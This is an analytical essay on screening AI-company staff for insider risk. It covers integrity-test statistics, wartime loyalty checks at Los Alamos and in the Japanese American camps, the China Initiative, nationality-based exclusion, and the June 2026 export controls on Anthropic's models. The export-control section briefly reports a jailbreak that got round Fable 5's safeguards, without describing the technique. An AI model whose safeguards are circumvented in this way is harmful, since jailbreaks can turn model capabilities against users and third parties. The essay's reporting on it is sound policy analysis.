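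The outcomes in all these analyses were ordinary workplace problems, such as theft of cash and stock, absence, lateness, drug use, violence and rule-breaking. About three quarters of the coefficients in the Ones report came from service industries, especially retail. In *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones reported correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 with admitted abuse among students and employees. None of these studies measured whether anyone passed secrets to a competitor or a foreign state.

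### Applicants who shade their answers

Applicants want the job, so they probably make themselves look better than they are. The Ones report allows an indirect test of whether this ruins the results, because current employees have less reason to pretend. If it does, applicants' scores should be much less predictive than employees' scores.

The corrected correlation between integrity test scores and job performance was higher for applicants (0.40) than for employees (0.29), while the correlation with misconduct was somewhat lower for applicants (0.44 against 0.54). Ones and colleagues also thought that people in complex jobs might be better at disguising themselves, but the correlation with misconduct was higher in complex jobs (0.68) than in simple ones (0.43). The estimate for complex jobs comes from only 2,246 people, and the team warned against firm conclusions.

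So applicants who shade their answers do not seem to destroy the average validity of these tests. The comparison between applicants and employees is rough, though, because the studies also differed in the tests and outcomes they used. Studies that rely on admissions can make a test look more accurate than it is, because someone who hides dishonesty on the test can hide it again when a researcher asks about theft, and the two answers then agree. Outside measures make the test look less accurate than it is, because they miss thieves who were never caught.

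An average can also hide the few people who matter most for security. If 4 people in a study of 2,000 give perfectly calculated false answers and the other 1,996 exaggerate a little, the correlation will hardly change. The test could still predict lateness fairly well while giving the employer no information about the 4.

### From a correlation to a list of names

Suppose that harmful insiders score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than other staff on a test of risk. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) If the company flags the 10% of staff with the highest scores, the cut-off is about 1.28 standard deviations above the average for ordinary staff, but only 0.78 above the average for insiders. The company would therefore flag about 22% of insiders.

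In a company with 2,000 staff and 4 harmful insiders, the test would flag 200 people, and on average 0.87 of them, or about one in 230, would be insiders. Picking 200 people at random would catch 0.4 on average, so the test roughly doubles the yield but still misses about three of the four insiders. The accuracy index for such a test is 0.64, compared with 0.86 for the polygraph in the laboratory.

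Half a standard deviation is close to what the meta-analyses would imply on the fairly generous assumption that everyone has some tendency towards workplace misconduct, and that stealing model weights lies at the extreme end of that tendency. The most extreme 0.2% of people would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A test that correlates at 0.15 with the tendency, the figure Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for employee records, would place them 0.15 × 3.2, or about 0.5, standard deviations above the average score.

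| Correlation with the tendency | Insiders' average score, in standard deviations above other staff | Share of insiders flagged | Expected insiders among 200 people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.8 |
| 0.32 | 1.0 | 39% | 1.6 |
| 0.47 | 1.5 | 59% | 2.4 |

Even with the most favourable figure in the table, only about one in 84 of the people flagged would be a harmful insider. That figure assumes that people who would steal weights are also more prone to ordinary misconduct, which could easily be wrong. Ana Montes rose to a senior post while spying for Cuba, an unlikely career for someone who skips work and steals office supplies. If weight theft is unrelated to ordinary misconduct, the test would flag 10% of insiders and 10% of everyone else.

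### Hiring, and the missing validation study

An AI developer could still have good reasons to use an integrity test. In most of these studies, people with poor scores were somewhat worse employees on average, and an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants benefits from a small improvement in its chances of hiring well. Structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions about past or hypothetical work situations, have a similar record. Personality-based tests partly measure carefulness, so they may also help with careless insiders, though the meta-analyses did not test for this.

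A high risk score is a poor reason to refuse anyone access to weights. At most it might justify an extra reference call, though calls for all 200 names on the list would take some time.

Nobody appears to have validated these tests against theft of AI assets. In 2003 the National Research Council found no literature linking them to the conduct that matters in national security. A developer would face the same obstacle, a shortage of known offenders. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need test scores from about 30 harmful insiders. If 0.2% of staff are harmful, researchers would have to test more than 15,000 people with access and then find out, over several years, which of them had stolen something. They would miss every thief the company never caught. Testing known thieves after an arrest would be quicker, but those people would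 have new reasons to distort their answers, and their scores might differ from those they would have had as applicants.

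## Wartime loyalty checks: the atomic bomb project and the 1943 questionnaire

In 1943 US officials were judging the loyalty of scientists they were considering for the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, New Mexico. They were also deciding which of the Japanese Americans they had locked up in ten guarded camps were loyal enough to leave. Both decisions depended heavily on whom people knew and what they said about their beliefs and loyalties. Historians have since learned a good deal about who did harm, so we can check how well these criteria worked.

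### How the bomb project cleared its staff

The US Army took over the atomic programme, known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes a routine clearance check for employees, followed by a fuller investigation if the first check found something worrying or too little information. Scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from territory under German or Japanese control, typically got the fuller investigation.

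Trained physicists were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". After the war, an intelligence officer under Groves proposed a standard form for every applicant, according to Y-12 (2014), a history from one of the project's plants in Tennessee. The form, called the Personnel Security Questionnaire, asked about loyalty and personal history.

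Groves relied at least as much on limiting what each person knew. Employees were supposed to know only what their own jobs required, and to work in small teams that did not discuss one another's tasks. The physicist Leo Szilard blamed this policy for an 18-month delay in realising that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Information was shared more freely within Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* says that anyone there could read a document if it would help them work more effectively, and that scientists attended a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work despite Groves's objections.

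FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations and that counterintelligence officers found about a hundred instances of espionage. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, which claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. At least two scientists at Los Alamos had already leaked substantial information by then or would soon do so.

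### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs had been a communist and anti-Nazi agitator in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. He studied physics at Bristol and Edinburgh, and the British interned him in Canada for several months as a German national. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted him for atomic research in Birmingham. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls as recalling some difficulty over the clearance. Officials at first told Peierls to employ Fuchs without explaining the work, but they gave way after he replied that Fuchs would be useless to him on those terms.

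Fuchs began spying almost at once. According to a Soviet intelligence file, he was recruited in August 1941 through another exiled German communist, while The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* says he volunteered in 1942. When he went to the United States in 1943, Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its security service had cleared every member of the British team. The Americans therefore relied on a British decision that had itself been doubtful. They did much the same in 1947, when the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for another visit about two weeks after the British asked.

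The British authorities knew about Fuchs's communist past because they had received information about it from Germany. After the war he worked at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says the service reviewed his record there, including the old allegations, and found nothing incriminating. He kept spying until 1949, when American codebreakers working on Soviet messages in the VENONA project exposed him. *What's the Context?* (2020), by UK government historians, recounts that he confessed and that a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950.

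The warning was less obvious in 1941 than it seems now. Britain was at war with Germany, and a refugee who had fought the Nazis was very unlikely to be a German agent, though the same record should have worried anyone concerned about Soviet spying. The project's leaders expected Germany to spy on them and found no sign that it had, while the serious espionage came from the Soviet Union, their ally. A person's beliefs are evidence only of whether they might help particular adversaries, so an employer has to decide beforehand which adversaries it is worried about.

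Fuchs's early intentions also seem to have been limited. In his confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had first expected only to tell the Russians that work on an atomic bomb was under way. He ended up giving them details of its design. If someone had asked him in 1941 how far he would go, even a sincere answer might have been wrong.

### Theodore Hall

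Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and became the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he worked on the implosion system for the plutonium bomb. His hiring seems to have caused no alarm, and the Soviets did not have to recruit him. In October 1944 he used his 19th birthday as a pretext for a trip to New York, where he and his friend Saville Sax each set out to find a Soviet agent. According to Bunk, the agents they found were sceptical until Hall showed them convincing information.

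Hall appears to have formed his reasons for helping Moscow while working at the laboratory. Gusterson (2023) writes that he was troubled by reports that Groves had described the Soviet Union as the bomb's real target. In 1997 Hall said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous. His wife, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, dated his decision to October 1944, some months after the laboratory hired him. These explanations came long after the event, but they fit the dates. If Hall had been asked on his first day whether he was willing to help Moscow, he might have honestly answered "no".

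The Independent's *Obituary* judged that Hall was probably Moscow's most valuable atomic spy after Fuchs. VENONA identified Hall in 1949, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so the Soviets could use each man's reports to check the other's. If the British had refused to clear Fuchs, the Soviets would still have had Hall as a source on the plutonium bomb.

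### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had far more visible communist ties than Hall. He had supported communist-front organisations in the 1930s, and until the spring of 1942 he gave money for Spanish war relief through Communist Party channels. His wife, his brother and his sister-in-law were former communists. Groves knew most of this when he appointed Oppenheimer in February 1943. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance at the time.

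That June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash suggested replacing him or training a possible successor, but his actual recommendation was to warn Oppenheimer and give him two bodyguards who would also watch him. He reasoned that Oppenheimer would protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring. Pash was relying on Oppenheimer's incentives and on continued observation, which are both easier to assess than his loyalties.

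In July 1943, Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "irrespective of the information" about him, calling him "absolutely essential". Groves admitted four years later that no agency responsible only for military security would have agreed to the clearance. He also thought Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal, and nobody has shown that Groves was wrong.

Oppenheimer then gave security officers a better reason to doubt him. In August 1943 he told Pash that a friend had been a go-between for Soviet representatives and staff at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, but refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend was Haakon Chevalier, a professor of romance languages, who probably passed on nothing. Oppenheimer later admitted that he had repeatedly lied to security officers about the affair.

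In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, citing defects of character, including these lies, and associations it considered imprudent. Most of the evidence was more than ten years old, but by then the bomb was finished and officials in Washington had become much more afraid of communists. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls the motive for the hearing a sham, since nobody seriously thought Oppenheimer was a spy, and says its organisers had prejudged it. Oppenheimer could not see all the evidence, because some of it was classified and the commission had suspended his clearance.

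Wellerstein nevertheless finds it hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standards for a clearance. Lying to security officers is serious under any system, and he argues that people today would worry if the director of a weapons laboratory had many friends and relatives in a radical group of any kind. He thinks the commission would probably have reached the same result if it had followed its own rules. Henry Smyth, the commissioner who dissented, thought Oppenheimer was flawed but not a security risk.

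The energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision in December 2022. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says the commission's process was flawed and broke its own regulations. The department praised Oppenheimer's loyalty but did not rule that his associations were irrelevant or that lying to investigators was acceptable.

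### How much communist ties revealed

A rule against anyone with communist associations would have kept out Fuchs, one of the two most valuable spies, but admitted Hall, the other. It would also have kept out Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director.

Other evidence supports the rule. Soviet intelligence officers looked for helpers among American communists and their sympathisers. In October 1942 a leading West Coast communist advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about its secret work. He and other communists or sympathisers there passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. Communist ties therefore probably made a scientist more likely to be a Soviet spy, and officials had reason to ask about them.

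How much known communist ties raised the chance that a scientist was a spy depends on how common such ties were among harmless scientists. Suppose one scientist in 500 was a Soviet spy and half the spies had known communist ties.

| Share of harmless scientists with communist ties | Chance that a scientist with ties was a spy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 51 |
| 20% | 1 in 201 |

These figures are invented. In the first row, the ties are a strong signal, because spies are ten times as likely as other scientists to have them, but a ban would still exclude 50 harmless scientists for each spy. The second row is probably closer to the truth for Oppenheimer's circle, because left-wing politics was common among his students, colleagues and relatives during the Depression.

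In either row, the ties justify a closer look. At Berkeley, investigators had specific evidence of people passing on information and could identify the employees involved. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. The British had a similar reason to examine Fuchs more closely in 1941, when he was meeting Soviet contacts. Investigating those meetings could have revealed more than his old politics. The later review of his record covered mostly evidence MI5 already had.

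### Questions 27 and 28

Officials took a different approach with the Japanese Americans in the camps, asking them directly about their loyalty. By October 1942 the government was holding, without individual charges, more than 100,000 people it had removed from the West Coast. Many were Issei, immigrants from Japan whom US law barred from becoming citizens. Their American-born children, the Nisei, were citizens. According to *Personal Justice Denied*, a federal commission's report, the War Department decided in January 1943 to form a Nisei combat unit and to use a questionnaire to find loyal recruits. The War Relocation Authority (WRA), the civilian agency that ran the camps, extended the questioning to everyone over 17, hoping to speed up releases.

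Question 27 asked Nisei men of draft age whether they would serve in combat wherever the Army ordered them. The version for women and the Issei asked whether they would join the women's corps or the Army Nurse Corps. Question 28 asked people to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States, defend it from attack and forswear allegiance to the Japanese emperor or any other foreign power.

Each of these questions combined several. An Issei who answered "yes" to the original question 28 would give up her only nationality and could become stateless. The WRA quickly corrected the question. According to the National Park Service, the new wording at the Manzanar camp asked whether people were sympathetic to the United States and would defend it. Many Issei there then answered "yes", although their loyalties had presumably not changed.

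Some Nisei thought the word "forswear" was a trick, because a person can give up an allegiance only after having had it. A "yes" to question 27 might also count as volunteering for the Army. A loyal man could hesitate to answer "yes" because he had dependants, or relatives in Japan whom the authorities there might punish.

The WRA counted 77,957 people who were eligible to register. Their answers to question 28 were as follows.

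| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified "yes" | 68,018 | 87% |
| "No" | About 5,300 | 7% |
| Qualified answer, no answer or no registration | About 4,600 | 6% |

Young men were the least willing to say "yes". About 22% of the roughly 21,000 eligible Nisei men refused, qualified their answer or said "no", compared with about 9% of everyone else. The Army might send these men into combat, and their own government had classed them with enemy aliens although they were citizens, so both fear and resentment may explain the difference. Lyon's *Questions 27 and 28* gives a much higher number, about 20,000, for people who refused, qualified their answers or said "no" to at least one of the two questions.

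### What people meant by "no"

Some people who answered "no" felt more loyal to Japan. The Western Defense Command, the Army headquarters that had carried out the removal, took the results as proof that many in the camps were disloyal. But Dillon Myer, who ran the WRA, thought many people had answered "no" out of anger at the government or despair about the future, and much of the later testimony supports him.

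One man told the commission that he had answered "no" to both questions because the government had violated his rights and he wanted to fight back. Another, who was 19 and the eldest son, worried all the way to the administration building about what his answer would do to his parents and siblings. He said "no" to military service and "yes" to allegiance. The title of the Los Angeles Times' *My mother said, ‘Let’s declare no-no ... we’ll keep the family together.’* gives one mother's reason for choosing her family's answers. Other people were afraid that the WRA would push them out of the camps, because the form for women and the Issei was titled "Application for Leave Clearance". They had lost their homes and businesses and had no idea how they would live in a strange and hostile city.

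Opler, an analyst who studied the camps for the government, noticed something similar among the Kibei (Nisei who had gone to school in Japan). In a report quoted in the National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study/Special History Study*, he wrote that many had not answered question 28 "on its merits" and were using it to deal with the draft.

The results also varied widely between camps. Densho (2018), an organisation that documents the incarceration, reports that 42% of people at Tule Lake in California refused to answer or said "no" to both questions, compared with less than 3% at Minidoka and Amache. At Minidoka, the director consulted Issei leaders beforehand and allowed thorough discussion. At Tule Lake, officials took no comments from the audience and announced that registration was compulsory. Differences in loyalty between the camps' populations seem unlikely to explain a gap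 that large.

The government did not remove or detain most Japanese Americans in Hawaii, and nearly 10,000 Nisei there volunteered for the new unit, about a third of those of draft age. Of the roughly 10,000 men in the camps whom the War Department considered eligible, 1,208 volunteered according to the WRA, or 805 according to Densho. Hawaii differed in other ways, but how the government had treated the people it was asking surely accounts for a large part of the gap.

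The questionnaire may have created some of the disaffection it was supposed to measure. Densho reports 52 requests to move to Japan in January 1943, before registration began, 987 in February, and 1,514 in April.

### Release boards and Tule Lake

After registration, a mostly military panel called the Japanese American Joint Board advised the WRA on whom to release. General John DeWitt, head of the Western Defense Command, had asked what the board would do about someone it had no information about. If it presumed loyalty, it would undermine the case for the mass removal, and if it presumed disloyalty, it could clear hardly anyone. The board never settled this. After trying a points system, it adopted a list of factors that counted against a person, such as schooling in Japan, substantial deposits in Japanese banks or a leading role in a foreign-controlled organisation, all of which were legal.

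The board recommended against releasing 12,600 people, about a third of its cases, but the WRA reportedly released half of them anyway. None of these more than 6,000 people committed any known espionage or sabotage. Employers almost never get evidence like this, because they seldom see what rejected applicants would have done with access. If one in 2,000 of the people the WRA released had been a spy or saboteur whom the authorities would have caught, the chance of seeing no cases would have been only about 5%. The WRA may have chosen the safer half, and few of them can have had access to important secrets, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the board's view that a third of the people it examined were dangerous.

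In July 1943 the WRA announced that it would move people to Tule Lake if it considered them disloyal. They included people who had asked to go to Japan, and people who had said "no" to question 28 or refused to answer it and had not changed their response. Soldiers put up a double fence eight feet high and lined up six tanks in view of the residents. Of the 18,422 people held there between September 1943 and May 1944, 68% were US citizens. The WRA held 26% of the total because of the questionnaire and 39% because they had asked to go to Japan, and another 31% were relatives of someone it had segregated.

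Before the move, officials held new hearings for people who had given the "wrong" answer, and most of them stuck to it. By then everyone knew what the answers led to, so the responses at these hearings partly reflected where people wanted to live. Some people already at Tule Lake professed disloyalty to avoid moving again, and some Issei elsewhere did so to get back to California.

The sensible answer for a Japanese agent was "yes", since "no" would have attracted attention and "yes" could lead to release or even a place in the Army. If ten agents had been in the camps and all had reasoned this way, officials looking for them among the 5,300 people who said "no" would have found none. A direct question about allegiance can therefore be worse than useless, because it sends investigators towards people who are angry enough to say "no" and away from anyone with a secret to protect. Other people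 could report Fuchs's past, but he would not have disclosed his meetings with the Soviets on any form.

### The federal loyalty programme

President Harry Truman extended loyalty checks to the whole federal civil service in March 1947. His order, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Executive Order 9835* (1947), called the loyalty of the overwhelming majority of employees "beyond question". By March 1948, according to EBSCO, boards had reviewed more than 420,000 people, investigated 399 of them further and found 8 cases of disloyalty. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to a reasonable doubt about loyalty, which in effect made suspected employees prove their innocence. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* cites estimates that, from 1947 to 1956, the government screened over five million workers and dismissed about 2,700, while another 12,000 resigned. The programme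 appears to have uncovered no spies in its first five years. It may have scared off a few, possibly including some of the 12,000, but others probably resigned because they had once joined a strike or a protest and did not want to explain it to a board.

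## Nationality as a criterion: the China Initiative and the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Truman's loyalty boards mostly looked for communists. Since 2018, US officials worried about stolen technology have paid more attention to ties with particular countries, above all China. The Justice Department's China Initiative made such ties a priority for prosecutors from 2018 to 2022, and the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models by nationality for 18 days in June 2026. How well nationality predicts insider risk depends on the nationalities of harmful insiders and how many harmless people share them.

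### What the China Initiative prosecuted

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. He told prosecutors to prioritise trade secret theft and to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers and others who were not intelligence officers but whom China might use to obtain technology. Earlier that year, FBI director Christopher Wray had said that nearly all the bureau's field offices saw China using professors, scientists and students to gather information. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review article, opens with Wray's remarks.

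Some cases involved economic espionage, which in US law means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Others involved hacking or illegal exports. A growing share were "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs, grants or affiliations from the US agencies that funded them. Prosecutors could bring such a case without alleging that the academic had passed a secret to anyone.

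The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so three reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled their own list from press releases and court records. The list, published in December 2021, included 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That share was low partly because some cases were still pending and others involved hackers in China whom no US court could try.

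Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, ended the programme in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that bias had influenced any prosecution, and that China's government remained a serious threat. But he acknowledged that grouping the cases under one label had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He also promised closer supervision of cases about academics' disclosures, including more scrutiny of whether the evidence showed intent to deceive.

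### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

In January 2021, the FBI arrested Gang Chen, a Chinese-born US citizen and professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for failing to tell the Energy Department about Chinese affiliations when he applied for a grant, and with failing to report a foreign bank account. They did not charge him with giving secrets to China, but the US attorney in Boston told reporters that the allegations suggested loyalty to China as well as greed.

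MIT's president replied that a large sum from a university in Shenzhen, which prosecutors had linked to Chen, was for a collaboration with MIT and not for Chen personally. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, after Energy Department officials told them that the application had not required Chen to disclose the affiliations and that knowing about them would not have changed the grant decision.

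Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was a Canadian citizen born in China. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* describes him as the first academic charged under the initiative to go on trial. Federal law restricts NASA from funding work with China or Chinese institutions, and prosecutors accused Hu of hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology to get NASA funding. The FBI had first suspected him of spying and had watched him and his son for almost two years. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information to justify the surveillance.

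The jury could not agree, and prosecutors asked for another trial, but Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu that September before it could take place. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA. The agency had received the research it paid for, and the university's guidance on the NASA restriction had been unclear. By then Hu had lost his job and spent months under house arrest. The university later took him back.

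Both prosecutions depended on the inference that an academic who left an affiliation off a form must have hidden it, and that if he had hidden it, he was probably working for China. In Chen's case, the first step failed because the form had not asked for the information. Hu did omit an affiliation, but prosecutors could not show that he intended to deceive anyone. An omission is good evidence of dishonesty only if the question was clear and the person understood it.

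Even a deliberate omission is weak evidence of espionage if many harmless people also leave things out. Suppose that one in 1,000 academics with Chinese collaborators is a spy, that 80% of spies leave an affiliation off a form, and that 10% of the others do so from carelessness or to avoid paperwork. In that case, about one in 126 omissions would come from a spy.

MIT Technology Review also reported on a study of Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020 by Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at a Houston law school. The study found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted. Prosecutors could have charged them on weaker evidence, but defendants who stayed abroad could also have lowered the conviction rate. The Committee of 100 (2021), an association of prominent Chinese Americans that published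 the study, accepted in its foreword that concern about Chinese espionage was legitimate but objected to the harm that the Justice Department's methods did to innocent people.

### Why officials look at China

Supporters of the initiative could cite convictions of real spies. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Xu had arranged for one of the company's engineers to give a talk in China, and then asked him for technical information. The engineer was an ordinary employee with family in China, and recruiters often find people through such ties. Another jury convicted the chemist Xiaorong You of stealing formulas for drinks-can coatings from her employers to set up a company in China with government support.

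Legal pressure is a second reason. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to help with state intelligence work, and a person with parents in Shanghai may find such a request hard to refuse wherever they live. In June 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited this law when they asked the energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to US national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in fiscal 2025. The senators called this a "systemic exposure", but the count does not show how many visitors took anything.

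China also runs talent schemes that offer researchers money, posts and laboratories. They mostly pay for ordinary research, but an offer can come with an expectation that the researcher will bring an employer's technology. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had applied to one, as had people with no Chinese background. Screening by nationality alone would not have flagged Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and joined the Thousand Talents Plan. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to federal investigators about his involvement in the plan.

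The Washington Examiner opinion article *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy* argues that nearly all Chinese spy cases involve ethnic Chinese people in some way. This is surely partly true, since an intelligence service will find it easier to approach people who speak its language and visit the country. But investigators who believe it will find more cases involving ethnic Chinese people. The Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, whereas Kim found that just under half of the defendants in his study had allegedly stolen secrets to benefit China. The two figures cover different periods and sets of charges, which probably explains some of the gap.

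### Where convicted spies were born

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Nowrasteh (2021) tried to identify everyone convicted of espionage or a related crime in the United States between 1990 and 2019. He found 1,485 people, of whom 583 (39%) were born in the United States, 184 (12%) were born in China, and 718 came from elsewhere or had unknown origins. He thinks he missed a few cases, and his definition is broad because it includes commercial theft of trade secrets that involved no foreign government.

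A Defense Department study summarised by FAS found that 65% of American spies were native-born, but those who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens or to have foreign ties. The study counted only Americans, which helps explain why its native-born share is much higher than Nowrasteh's.

Nowrasteh emphasises that only 184 of the convicted people came from China, which fairly answers the claim that nearly all spies do. But an employer deciding how to treat an applicant needs to know how often people born in China commit these crimes compared with other people. Over those 30 years, the US population included an average of very roughly 1.4 million people born in China and about 255 million born in the United States. The annual conviction rates were then about 1 in 230,000 for people born in China and 1 in 13 million for people born in the United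 States, so the first rate was more than 50 times the second.

This ratio almost certainly exaggerates the difference among people who apply to AI companies. People born in China are far more likely than the average American to work in engineering or research, so a larger share of them have access to trade secrets. If they are ten times as likely to have access, a ratio of 57 falls to about 6. Correcting for any extra attention from investigators would lower it further. Trade-secret thieves who wanted to start a business are also a different group from people who would give model weights to a state. Still, the ratio could well be above 1 for insiders working for China, and an argument against nationality bans should not assume otherwise.

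The absolute rate is low. At 1 in 230,000 a year, the chance of a conviction over a ten-year career is about 1 in 23,000. If nine spies escaped for every one convicted, the chance that a person spied during that career would still be only about 1 in 2,300.

### Excluding 600 of 2,000 employees

In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 staff and 4 harmful insiders, suppose that 600 of the staff share a nationality and that 2 of the 4 insiders are among them. One in 300 people in this group is harmful, compared with one in 700 of the other staff, so the group's risk is a little more than twice as high.

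If the company excludes all 600, it removes 598 harmless people and 2 harmful ones, leaving 2 other harmful insiders with access. If each harmful insider has a 50% chance of stealing the weights, the exclusion cuts the chance of at least one theft from 94% to 75%. Excluding 600 people at random would remove 1.2 harmful insiders on average, so selecting by nationality removes 0.8 more.

The company also has to replace the 600 people it has lost. If one in 700 of the new hires is harmful, the lower rate, it can expect about 0.9 harmful insiders among them. Replacing nearly a third of its staff would then reduce the expected total from 4 to about 2.9, and a state that had relied on its own nationals would have a reason to recruit other people.

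The result is sensitive to the ratio between the two groups' rates.

| How much likelier the 600 are to be harmful | Harmful people among the 600 | Harmless people excluded | Harmful insiders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 2.0 | 598 | 2.0 |
| 6 times | 2.9 | 597 | 1.1 |
| 57 times | 3.8 | 596 | 0.2 |

In the last row, exclusion nearly solves the company's problem. Anyone who believes the ratio is that high has a serious security argument for a ban, and objections have to be about the ban's drawbacks and fairness. But the number of harmless people excluded hardly changes from row to row, and even in the last row only one in 156 excluded people is harmful.

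Screening by nationality would be unusually damaging for a frontier AI developer. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the national security law website Just Security, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, and that 72% of the AI researchers educated there now work at US institutions. Researchers rejected by American employers might take their knowledge to China, which actively recruits them.

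### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included "deemed exports", meaning releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

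The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in its US offices as well as customers abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. The company could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers in the US.

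In its letter, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the government cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns.

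None of these accounts includes an accusation against an Anthropic employee. If the worry was a jailbreak, the nationality of the company's engineers had little bearing on it. The order covered them because Lutnick used export law, which divides people into US persons and foreign persons.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted some of the people affected. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered those employees as a group, as the original restriction had. It did not extend to Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again.

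On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that earlier rules had dealt with model weights or source code, whereas the June letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use as an export, although the department had concluded in three advisory opinions published since 2009 that using software over the internet was not one. A customer with staff in Canada sued. On 18 June, before the withdrawal, Rep. Liccardo's office asked Lutnick in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) to explain what looked like a significant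 new use of export law.

The usual legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents as well as citizens, which also limits what such an order could do about insiders. Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, were both permanent residents at the time of the conduct prosecutors described, so a licence requirement for foreign persons would not have applied to either.

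Later federal action has concentrated on hardware. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole for Chinese companies. The rule concerns who rents the computers, not the nationality of an AI developer's staff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports bipartisan pressure in Congress for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

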